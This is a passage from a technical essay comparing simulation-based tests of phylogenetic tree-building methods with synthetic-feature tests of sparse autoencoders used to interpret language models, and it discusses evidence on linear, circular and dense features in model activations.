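Supporters of parsimony objected to a different assumption. In the Mk model, a long branch raises the probability of change for every character at once. Goloboff, Torres Galvis and Arias Becerra, in *Weighted parsimony outperforms other methods of phylogenetic inference* (2018), complain that earlier tests treated anatomy in this respect as if it evolved like DNA, although such models were already known to be unfavourable to parsimony. They point out in a companion piece, *Parsimony and model-based phylogenetic methods for morphological data* (2018), that an expert on spider anatomy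 has to learn a new set of characters to work on beetles. When they used a simulator that relaxed the assumption, parsimony with equal weights did at least as well as the model-based methods, and parsimony with implied weights clearly did best. In the tests by Puttick and colleagues, implied weights had usually done worse than equal weights.

This reversal is not very surprising, because parsimony corresponds to a likelihood method in which each character has its own length for every branch (Huelsenbeck and colleagues, 2008). A simulator with shared branch lengths therefore favours Mk, while one in which characters change more independently is closer to parsimony's implicit assumptions.

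Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues (2018), in *Morphological Data Sets Fit a Common Mechanism Much More Poorly than DNA*, used real data to test the assumption that all characters share their branch lengths. Under this assumption, a branch that is long for skull characters, for example, should also tend to be long for limb characters. The researchers estimated branch lengths separately for different parts of the anatomy and checked whether the lengths were as strongly correlated as in data simulated with shared lengths. Only 3 of 79 comparisons, from eight large anatomical data sets, were compatible with the assumption, compared with 28 of 66 for DNA.

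The comparisons are not all independent, but the difference is large and is probably the best evidence for parsimony. It does not show that parsimony finds better trees, because a false assumption may do little harm. To test this, Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues simulated characters that could change only in certain parts of the tree, which reproduced the weak correlations in real anatomy. Parsimony did at least as well as the Bayesian method. Their simulator is more realistic in this one respect, but it also violates an assumption that only the Bayesian method makes.

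In *Probabilistic methods outperform parsimony in the phylogenetic analysis of data*, Puttick, O'Reilly, Pisani and Donoghue responded with a simulator that assigns states to the species at random, with constraints based on real data sets, and has no model of change along branches. The model-based methods won again. This weakens the claim that they had won earlier only because the simulator shared their branch lengths, though it is unclear how closely random assignment resembles evolution.

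### Tests on real data

Another way to answer the objection is to add a test that needs no simulator. Rivas and Eddy (2008), in *Probabilistic Phylogenetic Inference with Insertions and Deletions*, extended a likelihood program to use the gaps in an alignment, which most programs treat as missing data. They also built a sequence simulator from their new model. Its data would naturally suit the extended program, but they also tested the program on real alignments of ribosomal RNA and found it more accurate than the usual approach of ignoring the gaps.

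*Performance of tree-building methods using a morphological dataset* compares methods on real anatomical characters of hexapods, the group that includes insects. Biologists already have a well-supported hexapod tree to compare the results with. Because the characters weren't simulated, no method has the advantage of sharing a model with a simulator. But the reference tree is also a reconstruction, and any mistake in it would count against the methods that avoided that mistake.

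## Phylogenetics: how far simulated sequences are from real ones

The ranking of tree-building methods can depend on the simulator, so it matters how closely simulated sequences resemble real ones. In *Simulations of Sequence Evolution* (2023), Trost, Haag and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to tell real alignments from simulated ones. If the simulations were perfect, a classifier could do no better than chance. In most of the tests, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate.

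### Real or simulated?

Trost and colleagues took real DNA alignments from TreeBASE, a database of alignments from published studies, and protein alignments from HOGENOM, a database of gene families. Removing every column with a gap left 7,637 DNA alignments and 6,971 protein alignments. For each DNA alignment, they estimated the most likely tree and the parameters of a substitution model, then used both to simulate a matching alignment. They did this with five models of increasing complexity.

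They simulated the protein twins under seven models and based them less closely on the real alignments. They took the trees from those alignments but drew the twins' lengths at random from the range in the database. They did the same for the strength of rate variation in the models that included it. Two more DNA sets and one more protein set had gaps, for a total of 15 sets.

The researchers trained two classifiers on each set. One, a collection of boosted decision trees, used up to 23 measurements of each alignment, such as the proportion of columns in which every species has the same letter. The other, a neural network, received only the proportions of the letters in each column and had to learn which patterns in them were useful. The researchers trained each classifier on 90% of the alignments, tested it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

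The table gives the classifier's *balanced accuracy* for nine of the sets. This is the average of the proportion of real alignments it labelled as real and the proportion of simulated alignments it labelled as simulated, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated alignments | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, every change equally likely (Jukes–Cantor) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DNA, a separate rate for each pair of bases | 0.94 | 0.93 |
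| DNA, also with varying rates and some fixed positions | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA, also with gaps copied from the real alignment | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| DNA, with simulated gaps instead of copied ones | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Protein, every change equally likely | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Protein, rates estimated from a large database | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Protein, 256 sets of amino acid preferences and varying rates | 0.98 | 0.99 |
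| Protein, also with simulated gaps | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The neural network scored at least 0.93 on all 15 sets, and the boosted trees scored at least 0.98 on every protein set. More complex models did not reliably produce more realistic sequences. Letting rates vary between positions made simulated DNA harder for the boosted trees to recognise, but not for the network. For proteins, the network scored lowest on a fairly simple model and almost perfectly on the most complex ones.

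All the alignments came from AliSim, a simulator that Ly-Trong, Naser-Khdour and colleagues introduced in 2022 as an extension of the tree-building program IQ-TREE. They had validated it with a matched test, in which IQ-TREE reconstructed trees from 287 simulated alignments of 100 sequences each and got only about 1% of the internal branches wrong on average. This is good evidence that the code works, but the test could not show how much the alignments differed from real sequences. Trost and colleagues also tested a trained network on alignments from a different simulator with the same protein model, and it still scored 0.99, so AliSim's code does not seem to be at fault.

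### What gave the simulations away

In 14 of the 15 sets, the most useful clue for the boosted trees was that fast-changing positions cluster in real sequences. In TreeBASE, changes are most common near the two ends of an alignment. Standard simulators draw each position's rate independently, which scatters the fast-changing positions at random along the alignment.

The DNA set on which the boosted trees scored only 0.77 was an exception, because its changes also clustered near the ends. This may be because AliSim, when it imitates a particular alignment, can copy the gaps and also estimate a rate for each position from the real data. If so, the clustering came from the real alignment, not from a more realistic substitution model.

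A very simple classifier, given only the average proportion of each amino acid in a protein alignment, could tell simulated alignments from real ones. It scored above 0.94 on the models with many sets of preferences. Trost and colleagues could not explain this result, which especially surprised them because one of these models had been fitted to part of the same database. The same approach failed on DNA, with a score of 0.51, probably because the simulations used base frequencies estimated from each real alignment.

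Some of the difference may come from the trees, because any errors in the trees estimated from the real alignments carry over into the simulations. For the gapless proteins, the researchers estimated all the trees under one model, even when they simulated under another. The high protein scores therefore partly reflect how the simulated alignments were made, and a closer fit to each real alignment might have lowered them.

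A low score would not have proved that the simulations were realistic, because a classifier can overlook a difference or be poorly trained. The classifiers also did worse on alignments with little information about the tree. When all the sequences in an alignment are nearly identical, simulated data has few ways to differ from real data.

### A difference that cannot change the tree

The clustering of fast positions is a real failure of the simulators, but it has no effect on which tree a standard likelihood program chooses. Such a program treats the columns as independent, so it scores a tree $T$ by adding up one term for each of the $n$ columns $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

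$$\log L(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid T)$$

Shuffling the columns of a real alignment would destroy the clustering and leave this sum unchanged for every tree. It would also leave the parsimony score unchanged, since parsimony adds up the changes column by column. Clustering could still make a program too confident, because neighbouring positions that evolve together provide less independent evidence than the program assumes.

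When Trost and colleagues removed the six measurements of how randomly the changes were spread along the sequence, the boosted trees' score dropped from 0.89 to 0.61 on the most complex gapless DNA model. The remaining measurements included the branch lengths of the estimated tree and how much 100 parsimony trees disagreed. By these measures, which are much closer to what biologists care about, the simulated DNA was hard to distinguish from real DNA. The neural network scored 0.94 on the same set, so other differences remain, but the score doesn't show whether they affect the tree.

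Real data show some signs of being harder to analyse. Parsimony trees from the same real alignment tended to differ from each other more than those from its simulated counterpart, although the gap narrowed as the DNA models became more complex. Trost and colleagues also cite Guindon and colleagues (2010), who found that the likelihood varies more smoothly from tree to tree in simulated data. A program searching for the best tree is less likely to get stuck on a poor one with such data, so a simulated test could make its search look better than it is.

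### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A more direct way to learn which differences matter is to simulate data that violate a method's assumptions and count the mistakes. Holder did this in *Evaluating the performance of phylogenetic inference methods on heterogeneous data*, a talk on research that appeared in 2008. The simulator was unusually detailed, giving each of the 376 amino acid positions in cytochrome *b*, a protein that animals need for respiration, its own preferences among the 20 amino acids. That takes 19 numbers per position, or 7,144 in total, plus a few for the mutation process. Holder estimated them from 1,610 mammalian sequences.

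None of the tree-building methods assumed anything so complicated. Likelihood still performed well when it used the DNA sequences, while parsimony's accuracy depended heavily on the shape of the tree. Distance methods, which reduce an alignment to a table of differences between pairs of species, did much worse. In one of the comparisons, likelihood and a distance method used the same type of substitution model, so a closer match with the simulator cannot explain likelihood's advantage there.

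Analysing the amino acids instead of the DNA gave substantially worse trees, but the simulator may have caused this. Holder noticed that the simulated proteins varied too little on small trees, perhaps because the model estimated so many preferences that it overfitted the sequences. The simulator also used the same mutation process everywhere, which could make the results for DNA too optimistic. Holder called the results for randomly generated trees of 50 species "very preliminary".

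In *Phylogenetic Accuracy Under Non-stationary and Non-homogeneous Conditions*, Naser-Khdour, Minh and Lanfear (2026) tested the assumptions that Holder's simulator had kept. Most likelihood programs assume that evolution is *homogeneous*, with the same substitution rates on every branch, and *stationary*, with constant proportions of the four bases. To choose realistic violations, the researchers estimated rates and base frequencies from 32,666 sections of real DNA alignments. They then simulated sequences of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 positions on trees of 20 to 100 species in two ways.

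In the first, each branch inherited part of its substitution process from its parent branch and drew the rest at random from the real estimates. A weight $w$ between 0 and 1 set how much each branch inherited. In most of these simulations, a branch of length $d$ kept a share $w^d$ of its parent's process. With a weight of 0.01, a branch of length 0.02 keeps 91%. With a weight of 0, every branch gets a process unrelated to its parent's.

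In the second, two distant groups of species switched to the same new process while the rest of the tree kept the old one. This imitates convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages change in the same way.

| | Inherited process | Convergent process |
|---|---|---|
| Exact true tree found, no violation | about 25% | about 20% |
| Exact true tree found, strongest violation | about 25% | 0% |
| Average fit of estimated to true branch lengths ($R^2$) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

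The 19,800 simulations with inherited processes showed no detectable relationship between the strength of the violation and the error in the tree. Naser-Khdour and colleagues call likelihood "surprisingly robust" to such violations. The success rate of 25% is low partly because it counts only perfect trees as successes and includes alignments of just 100 positions, which often contain too little information to resolve every branch.

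Independent changes in the process affect each lineage differently, so they do not consistently favour one wrong tree. Convergence makes distant species misleadingly alike, as the long branches did in Felsenstein's example. Even so, the average distance from the true tree rose only when the two processes were very different, and one of the three measures of distance showed no correlation.

It is less clear how well this reassuring result applies to real data. Naser-Khdour and colleagues describe the violations in many real data sets as minor. But they also note that errors did increase with the violation in earlier work on real alignments, and infer that those alignments were probably closer to the convergent simulations. They also gave every position the same overall rate, so they did not test the combination of changing processes and uneven rates that real sequences have.

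### Checking the model against the data

A biologist with one real alignment needs to know whether *its* violations are the harmful kind. *Posterior predictive checking* is a way to look for them. It starts from the posterior, the probability distribution that a Bayesian program returns:

1. Fit the model to the real alignment and draw a tree and a set of model settings from the posterior.
2. Simulate an alignment of the same size from them.
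3. Repeat this many times, and compute the same summary number, or *test statistic*, for every simulated alignment and for the real one.
4. See whether the real value is typical of the simulated ones. If it is far outside their range, the model cannot reproduce that aspect of the data.

Unlike simulation-based calibration, which tests the code, posterior predictive checking tests the model, because the comparison includes real data.

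Suppose an alignment has four species and 1,000 positions. The letters G and C make up 60% of the sequence in species A and C, but 40% in B and D. A stationary model fits a single value of 50% to all four. In alignments simulated from this model, the G and C content of each species has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and two species almost never differ by more than 8 points. The model clearly fails to reproduce the real difference of 20 points, which is worrying if A and C are not close relatives.

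If the test statistic were instead the average G and C content of the whole alignment, the model would pass, because the real and simulated averages are both about 50%. This match was almost guaranteed, since the program estimated the average from the real data. If the statistic measured the clustering of fast positions, the model would probably fail, even though clustering cannot change the chosen tree. The biologist therefore has to choose statistics that are sensitive to harmful violations. *Differences in Performance among Test Statistics for Assessing Phylogenomic Model Adequacy* (Duchêne, Duchêne and Ho, 2018) compared several candidates and found that some work better than others.

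Choosing the best-fitting model from a list does not replace such a check, because all the models on the list may be wrong in the same harmful way. A model can also fit better overall but give worse estimates. Holder cites an example from Marshall and colleagues (2006), who analysed a gene whose letters form codons, groups of three that each specify an amino acid. Giving each of the three codon positions its own substitution model, but the same average rate, raised the log-likelihood from −10,415 to −9,942, a large improvement, but it also increased the total length of the tree from 1.13 to 2.00. Models that let the average rates differ as well fitted even better and returned the length to about 1.13 or 1.15. Comparing the number of changes at each codon position in real and simulated alignments would probably have exposed the problem.

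Naser-Khdour and colleagues recommend testing a model's assumptions before building a tree and the model's fit afterwards. A model can pass these tests and still produce data that differ from real sequences, because each test detects only the differences that its statistic measures. The classifiers of Trost and colleagues can find differences that nobody thought to measure, and biologists can then investigate whether those differences affect the tree.

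### Neural networks that learn from simulations

Unrealistic alignments are a bigger problem for neural networks that build trees, because these networks need many examples with known trees and so usually learn from simulated alignments. The review *Phylogenetic Methods Meet Deep Learning* (Braichenko, Borges and Kosiol, 2025) warns that a network can perform poorly if its training data differ severely from real data. It cites the classifier results as evidence that standard simulators are still too simple.

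A likelihood program is designed to ignore the order of the columns, but a network may be sensitive to it. If fast positions are always scattered evenly in its training data, the network can learn to depend on that pattern and make mistakes when fast positions cluster in real alignments. Shuffling the columns of the real alignments would remove this difference, but the mix of amino acids in the simulated data would still be unrealistic. As with learned solvers in imaging, testing the network on new alignments from the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

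According to Braichenko and colleagues, networks have beaten the traditional methods on some difficult alignments of four species. Larger trees built by combining these four-species results have been less accurate than trees from the traditional methods. Phyloformer, a newer network, handles larger trees directly. It is fast and about as accurate as the traditional methods, though it falls slightly behind on the shape of the tree as the number of sequences grows. Overall, networks have not yet overtaken likelihood and Bayesian methods.

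One remedy is a better simulator, and Braichenko and colleagues suggest that a network might learn to generate realistic alignments from real examples. Another is *domain adaptation*, which uses real alignments during training even though their trees are unknown. The network learns to summarise alignments so that real and simulated ones look alike, roughly the reverse of the classifiers that Trost and colleagues trained to tell them apart. Researchers have used this method in population genetics to detect natural selection and estimate recombination rates, and Braichenko and colleagues expect that it could work for trees. It would make a network less likely to rely on quirks of the simulator. But matching the summaries does not ensure that a given summary corresponds to the same tree in real and simulated data, and checking that would again require real alignments with known trees.

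## Sparse autoencoders and planted features: what they share, and whether it is true of real networks

Researchers who look for concepts inside large language models have no reference comparable to the well-supported evolutionary trees that biologists have for some groups of species, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts that any such model represents. They therefore test their tools on artificial data containing concepts they chose. One of the most popular tools, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), assumes that each data point is a sum of a few fixed directions, and most of the artificial data are built this way.

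### Features and superposition

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns each word or piece of a word into a long vector of numbers, called an *activation*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many of these studies use, the vector has 2,304 numbers. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept, such as French text or a mention of a dog. The activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent concepts in this way.

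A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than that. According to the theory of *superposition*, the network stores the extra concepts along directions that overlap. This works only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features share two dimensions. The first lies along the horizontal axis, the second points up and the third points down. If their strengths are 0.5, 1 and 0, the activation is (0.5, 1), and all three strengths are easy to read from it. If the third feature is also present, with a strength of 0.8, it cancels most of the second and the activation becomes (0.5, 0.2). Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would give the same vector, so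 no method can recover the true strengths from it. But if the second and third features each occur in 1% of activations, independently of each other, they occur together in only one activation in 10,000.

### Two equations of the same form

To make artificial activations, an experimenter chooses directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, draws a strength $c_i$ for each at random, with nearly all the strengths equal to zero, and computes

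$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. The directions are the *planted features*. An SAE then rewrites the activation in two steps:

$$f = \sigma\big(W(a-b') + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = \sum_{j=1}^{L} f_j w_j + b'$$

The first step, the *encoder*, multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets negative or small results to zero. Each of the $L$ numbers in $f$ is a *latent*. The second step, the *decoder*, multiplies each latent by its own direction $w_j$ and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and the offsets until $\hat a$ is close to $a$ while few latents are active. Some designs penalise active latents, and one called TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Ideally, each learned direction $w_j$ matches one of the features.

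The decoder's equation has the same form as the simulator's, so in inverse-problem terms the solver and the simulator share a forward model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a recipe for generating activations, and the SAE as the inverse of that recipe.

Unlike a deblurring method that is given the blur, an SAE has to learn the directions from the activations alone. Colton and Kress's "trivial inversion" is therefore not much of a danger, and SAEs often fail these tests. But when an SAE succeeds, its success may depend on the form it shares with the simulated data.

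SAEs also differ from the neural networks that learn from simulations to reconstruct images or evolutionary trees. To study a language model, researchers train a new SAE on that model's own activations instead of reusing one trained on artificial activations. Only the choice of design carries over from the test. A false assumption in the simulator can still mislead researchers, but it cannot get into the new SAE through the training data.

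### From toy models to a benchmark

Experiments of this kind began in this field in 2022. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues fed planted sparse features to tiny networks to see how training would arrange them. Sharkey and colleagues tested SAEs on planted features and scored each feature by its cosine similarity to the nearest learned direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use the same score and point out that earlier studies typically planted only about two features per dimension, which makes recovery easier.

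The recipe comes from older mathematics. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extends a standard model from dictionary learning, the general problem of finding directions whose sparse sums reproduce a data set. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all work on new SAE designs already includes a synthetic experiment, but they consider these experiments too small, some with fewer than ten features, and too different from each other for anyone to compare designs.

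The match between simulator and solver can be very close. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the simulator plants 100 random directions in 50 dimensions and activates exactly five of them each time. By default, the SAE has 100 latents and keeps exactly five. The simulator also adds a constant, very large in some runs, to one coordinate to imitate the extreme values in real activations. The data still fit the SAE's model, because the offset $b'$ can cancel any constant. If latents stop responding in this test, the fault therefore lies in how the SAE learns.

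### Two tests, part by part

Two tests from 2026 are much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the SynthSAEBench benchmark to be realistic, while Korznikov and colleagues designed their test to favour the SAE as much as possible in some respects.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the activations | Sum of fixed directions | Sum of fixed directions |
| Planted features | 16,384 in 768 dimensions | 3,200 in 100 dimensions |
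| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Average number of active features | 34 | 20 |
| Average number of active latents | 15 to 45 | 20 |
| How features occur | In hierarchies and with correlations | Independently |
| Added noise | None | None |

SynthSAEBench makes each activation by drawing a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold. The designers set the thresholds so that the most common feature occurs in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%. The program then applies a hierarchy to two-thirds of the features, which are arranged in 128 trees. Each feature in a tree has four more specific ones below it, down to three levels. A specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Only one of the four features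 directly below a given feature can be active at a time. Finally, the program draws the features' strengths, making specific features stronger where the general one is strong, and adds the features together at those strengths.

The hierarchy makes the SAE's penalty on active latents misleading. Suppose "dog" occurs only with "animal". An SAE with a separate latent for each needs two active latents for every dog. If the dog latent's direction also includes the animal direction, and the animal latent is inactive for dogs, one active latent reconstructs the input just as well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-latent example of this effect, called *absorption*, in which the reconstruction stays perfect while the penalty falls. SynthSAEBench therefore shares the SAE's forward model, but its hierarchy violates the SAE's prior.

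The number of latents does not match the number of features either. The benchmark's official page, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, recommends 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. On average, 34 features are active at once, and about 25 of them are among the 4,096 most common. The SAE has no latents left for the other nine. In this respect the benchmark resembles Siltanen's simulation on a finer grid with the same blur. Testing on SynthSAEBench is not an inverse crime by the definitions that depend on the grid, but it is one by Wirgin's broader definition, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso openly describe the simulator's assumptions.

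Korznikov and colleagues give the SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, neither of which a user of a real language model knows. Their features are also independent, so the simulator's model and the solver's are almost the same. This close match doesn't make the test easy, because their space is much more crowded than SynthSAEBench's, with 32 features per dimension instead of 21. A feature's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and the same calculation gives about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

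The encoder is the only part of an SAE with no counterpart in either simulator. The simulator starts with the strengths and adds up the directions, while the encoder has to recover the strengths from the sum in a single step. For example, suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, as in an arrangement used by Cui and colleagues, and have strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A program that searches for the combination with the fewest active features finds these strengths exactly. A simple encoder, which measures how far the activation extends in each direction and sets negative results to zero, returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses the second feature even though its directions are correct.

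Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of encoder recovers the exact features if they are so rare that two are almost never active together, and if no two directions have a positive overlap. Neither test is close to meeting the first condition, with 20 or 34 features active at a time. A failure to recover planted features can therefore come from the encoder even when the assumption about linear sums is true.

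### The lower-bound defence

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know that their data favour SAEs, and call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". They argue that a design that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Decode Research adds that the benchmark does not replace tests on real models.

The defence covers using the benchmark to reject designs and diagnose their faults, because failure on any matched test is informative, but the artificial data could be harder than real activations in some respects. The simulators place features in random directions, regardless of which ones occur together. Training a real network might arrange them more conveniently, for example by giving opposite directions to features that never occur together. Real features might also be sparser than the planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso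 concede that they do not know how to set the number of features, their correlations or their overlap. They chose the overlap to match a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody has counted the features in such a model.

They also draw the stronger conclusion that the bottleneck is the design and training of the SAEs, not the representation hypothesis. This does not follow, because the hypothesis could also be false. Imperfect results on linear data show that the designs have faults of their own, but if the hypothesis is false, a better design of the same kind would still fail on language models.

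The defence does not justify trusting the latents of an SAE design that passes a test on planted features. An SAE trained on a language model's activations returns latents whether or not those activations are sums of sparse features, and a good score on planted features is not evidence either way.

It also doesn't justify ranking designs for use on language models, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that such rankings carry over. Several patterns from language models reappear in their benchmark, including which designs reconstruct activations well and which find concepts well. This comparison is similar to a posterior predictive check in phylogenetics, with a few statistics chosen by the benchmark's designers. The matching patterns make the broad ranking more believable.

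The rankings on real models are less reliable than this comparison suggests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models. The measures gave moderately similar rankings of very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For variants of a single design, the correlation was only 0.08. Developers usually have to choose between such variants, and for that purpose there is hardly any reliable real ranking for SynthSAEBench to reproduce.

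The audit also uses SynthSAEBench to judge some of the SAEBench measures, by checking whether they give higher scores to SAEs that recover planted features better. This is a sensible check alongside the others Chanin uses. But if researchers keep or drop measures on this basis, tests on real models will also depend on the assumption that features are linear. The audit could not check two of the measures this way, because one needs natural-language text and the other needs a real language model.

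The ranking could also change with the simulator, as it did for parsimony and likelihood. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses what different encoders assume. Encoders that apply a separate threshold to each latent (ReLU and JumpReLU) work best if a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK can handle some curved boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents for every activation, so it suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. A simulator with concepts of very different dimensions would therefore disadvantage TopK, and one with curved boundaries would disadvantage ReLU and JumpReLU.

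### Testbeds between simulation and reality

Other testbeds leave more of the representation to training. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter plants features in the input $x$, and a small network is trained to compress them to $h = Wx$ and then reconstruct them. The sum of directions is still built in, because $Wx$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$. But training determines which features the network keeps and the direction of each. According to Shi and colleagues, these directions often form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

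When features are correlated, training can also place them close together or merge them. An SAE that finds one direction for two merged features would score worse against the list of planted features, even though it describes the network correctly. A direct simulator avoids this ambiguity only because it involves no trained network that could rearrange the features.

Some researchers plant whole programs instead of features. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of transformers trained to carry out known algorithms, so their weights are more natural than Tracr's. Researchers mainly use both to test methods that trace a computation through a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not consider InterpBench directly applicable to SAEs.

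Networks that learn board games are even closer to ordinary language models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used transformers trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The experimenter plants no features, but the rules determine where every piece stands after each move, so the latents can be compared with the actual board position.

| Testbed | What the experimenter knows | What training decides |
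|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench and similar simulators | Features, strengths and directions | Nothing |
| Tracr | The program and how the weights carry it out | Nothing |
| InterpBench | The program | The weights, within limits |
| Toy models of superposition | Input features and strengths | Which features to keep, and their directions |
| Board-game models | The position on the board | What to represent, and how |
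| Language models | Only properties of the text | What to represent, and how |

Tests lower in the table share less with the SAE, but their answers are less certain. The rules of chess give a list of properties, but the network may not use them and may have features not on the list. The hexapod tree had a similar weakness as a standard for tree-building methods.

### Evidence for linear features

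Many concepts have usable directions in real networks. Linear probes are classifiers that draw a flat boundary through activation space, and in the chess model they identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The SAEs did much worse, so they had failed to isolate information that was available in linear form.

A probe shows only that a direction carries information, not that the network uses it. Probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. Experiments that change the activations are better evidence of use. Shi and colleagues describe one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a harmful intention to the prompts cut its accuracy to 48%, and turning down a single latent associated with refusal restored it to 93%. This result is hard to explain unless that latent's direction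 has something to do with refusing, though the experimenters did not test broadly for side effects.

Marks and colleagues (2025) used latents to repair a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender. In a small model, 67 latents influenced the result. A person read their descriptions and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, whereas switching off 55 random latents had no effect.

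These results make it very likely that some features are close to linear. The simulators rely on the much stronger assumption that the whole activation is a sparse sum of such features.

### Circles and curves

The best-known exceptions are circles. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), found that activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in a two-dimensional part of the space, as do those for the months. In the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only this part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt changed the answers to simple questions about days and months almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

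An SAE can reconstruct a circle perfectly and still represent it badly. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. With one latent per day, two neighbouring latents can produce any point between them. But three latents 120 degrees apart can also produce every point on the circle, with at most two active at a time, and this remains true if all three are rotated by the same angle. All these solutions have zero error, but only the first has latents that stand for days. We therefore can't tell from good reconstruction whether the data contain seven separate features or a single circular one.

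Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation. They produced a similar circle by having a small network compress twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so the circle of months could also come from twelve one-dimensional features. If they are right, the one-direction assumption still holds, but the correlations between features determine their directions. SynthSAEBench and the test by Korznikov and colleagues both assume otherwise, because they choose directions without regard to which features occur together.

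Bhalla and colleagues found more curves in Llama-3.1-8B, for concepts such as colour, temperature and age. When they moved activations gradually from one value of a concept to another, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the curves affect the output. The study does not show how common the curves are, because the activations came from template sentences in which mainly one concept varied.

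They then trained SAEs of five designs on the model and kept those that reconstructed at least 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added latents one at a time to see how many it took to reproduce the shape. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the space containing the curve. Individual latents covered only parts of the curve. On the curve for years, some latents responded to a particular last digit, and so to one year in every ten, while others responded to a particular decade. Someone looking at any one of these latents would not guess that it belonged to a continuous scale.

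Hindupur and colleagues list other exceptions. A network may use a vector's length as well as its direction, so that a small value and a larger value in the same direction mean different things. No single threshold can isolate the meaning of the small value. Concepts also seem to differ in dimension. Earlier work found one direction for truth, two dimensions for days of the week and several for refusal.

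### What SAEs leave out

The sparsity assumption is harder to test, because an SAE is designed to return sparse latents from any data. Researchers therefore study the *residual*, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. If activations were sparse sums without noise, a sufficiently large and well-trained SAE should leave very little residual.

In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance in Gemma 2 9B, a larger version of the Google model:

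$$0.186 + 2.708\,L^{-0.317}$$

$L$ is again the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. With unlimited latents, 18.6% would remain, but this is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might do better.

Such a limit could mean that activations contain a *dense* part, spread over many directions and nearly always present. Gao and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this idea by training SAEs on purely random Gaussian vectors, which have no sparse features to find. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of latents reduces the error by only about 3% on these vectors, compared with 16% on activations from GPT-2, an early language model. If a random component were mixed in with real features, adding latents would therefore reduce its share of the error very slowly.

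Engels and colleagues also found that a linear formula could predict part of the residual from the activation, so the residual is not just random noise. The average $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. A linear formula predicted the residual's squared length even better, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95.

However, a predictable residual does not count strongly against sparse linear features. Suppose an SAE reconstructs some planted features perfectly and misses the rest, which carry a quarter of the variance. If the two groups are uncorrelated and each is spread evenly over all dimensions, the best linear prediction of the missing part is a quarter of the activation, and its $R^2$ is 0.25. This is within the range Engels and colleagues observed, even though every feature in the example is linear and sparse. Their finding that the $R^2$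 falls as SAEs get larger also fits this explanation. The apparent limit of 18.6% is harder to explain with missing features alone, but imperfect encoders may contribute to it.

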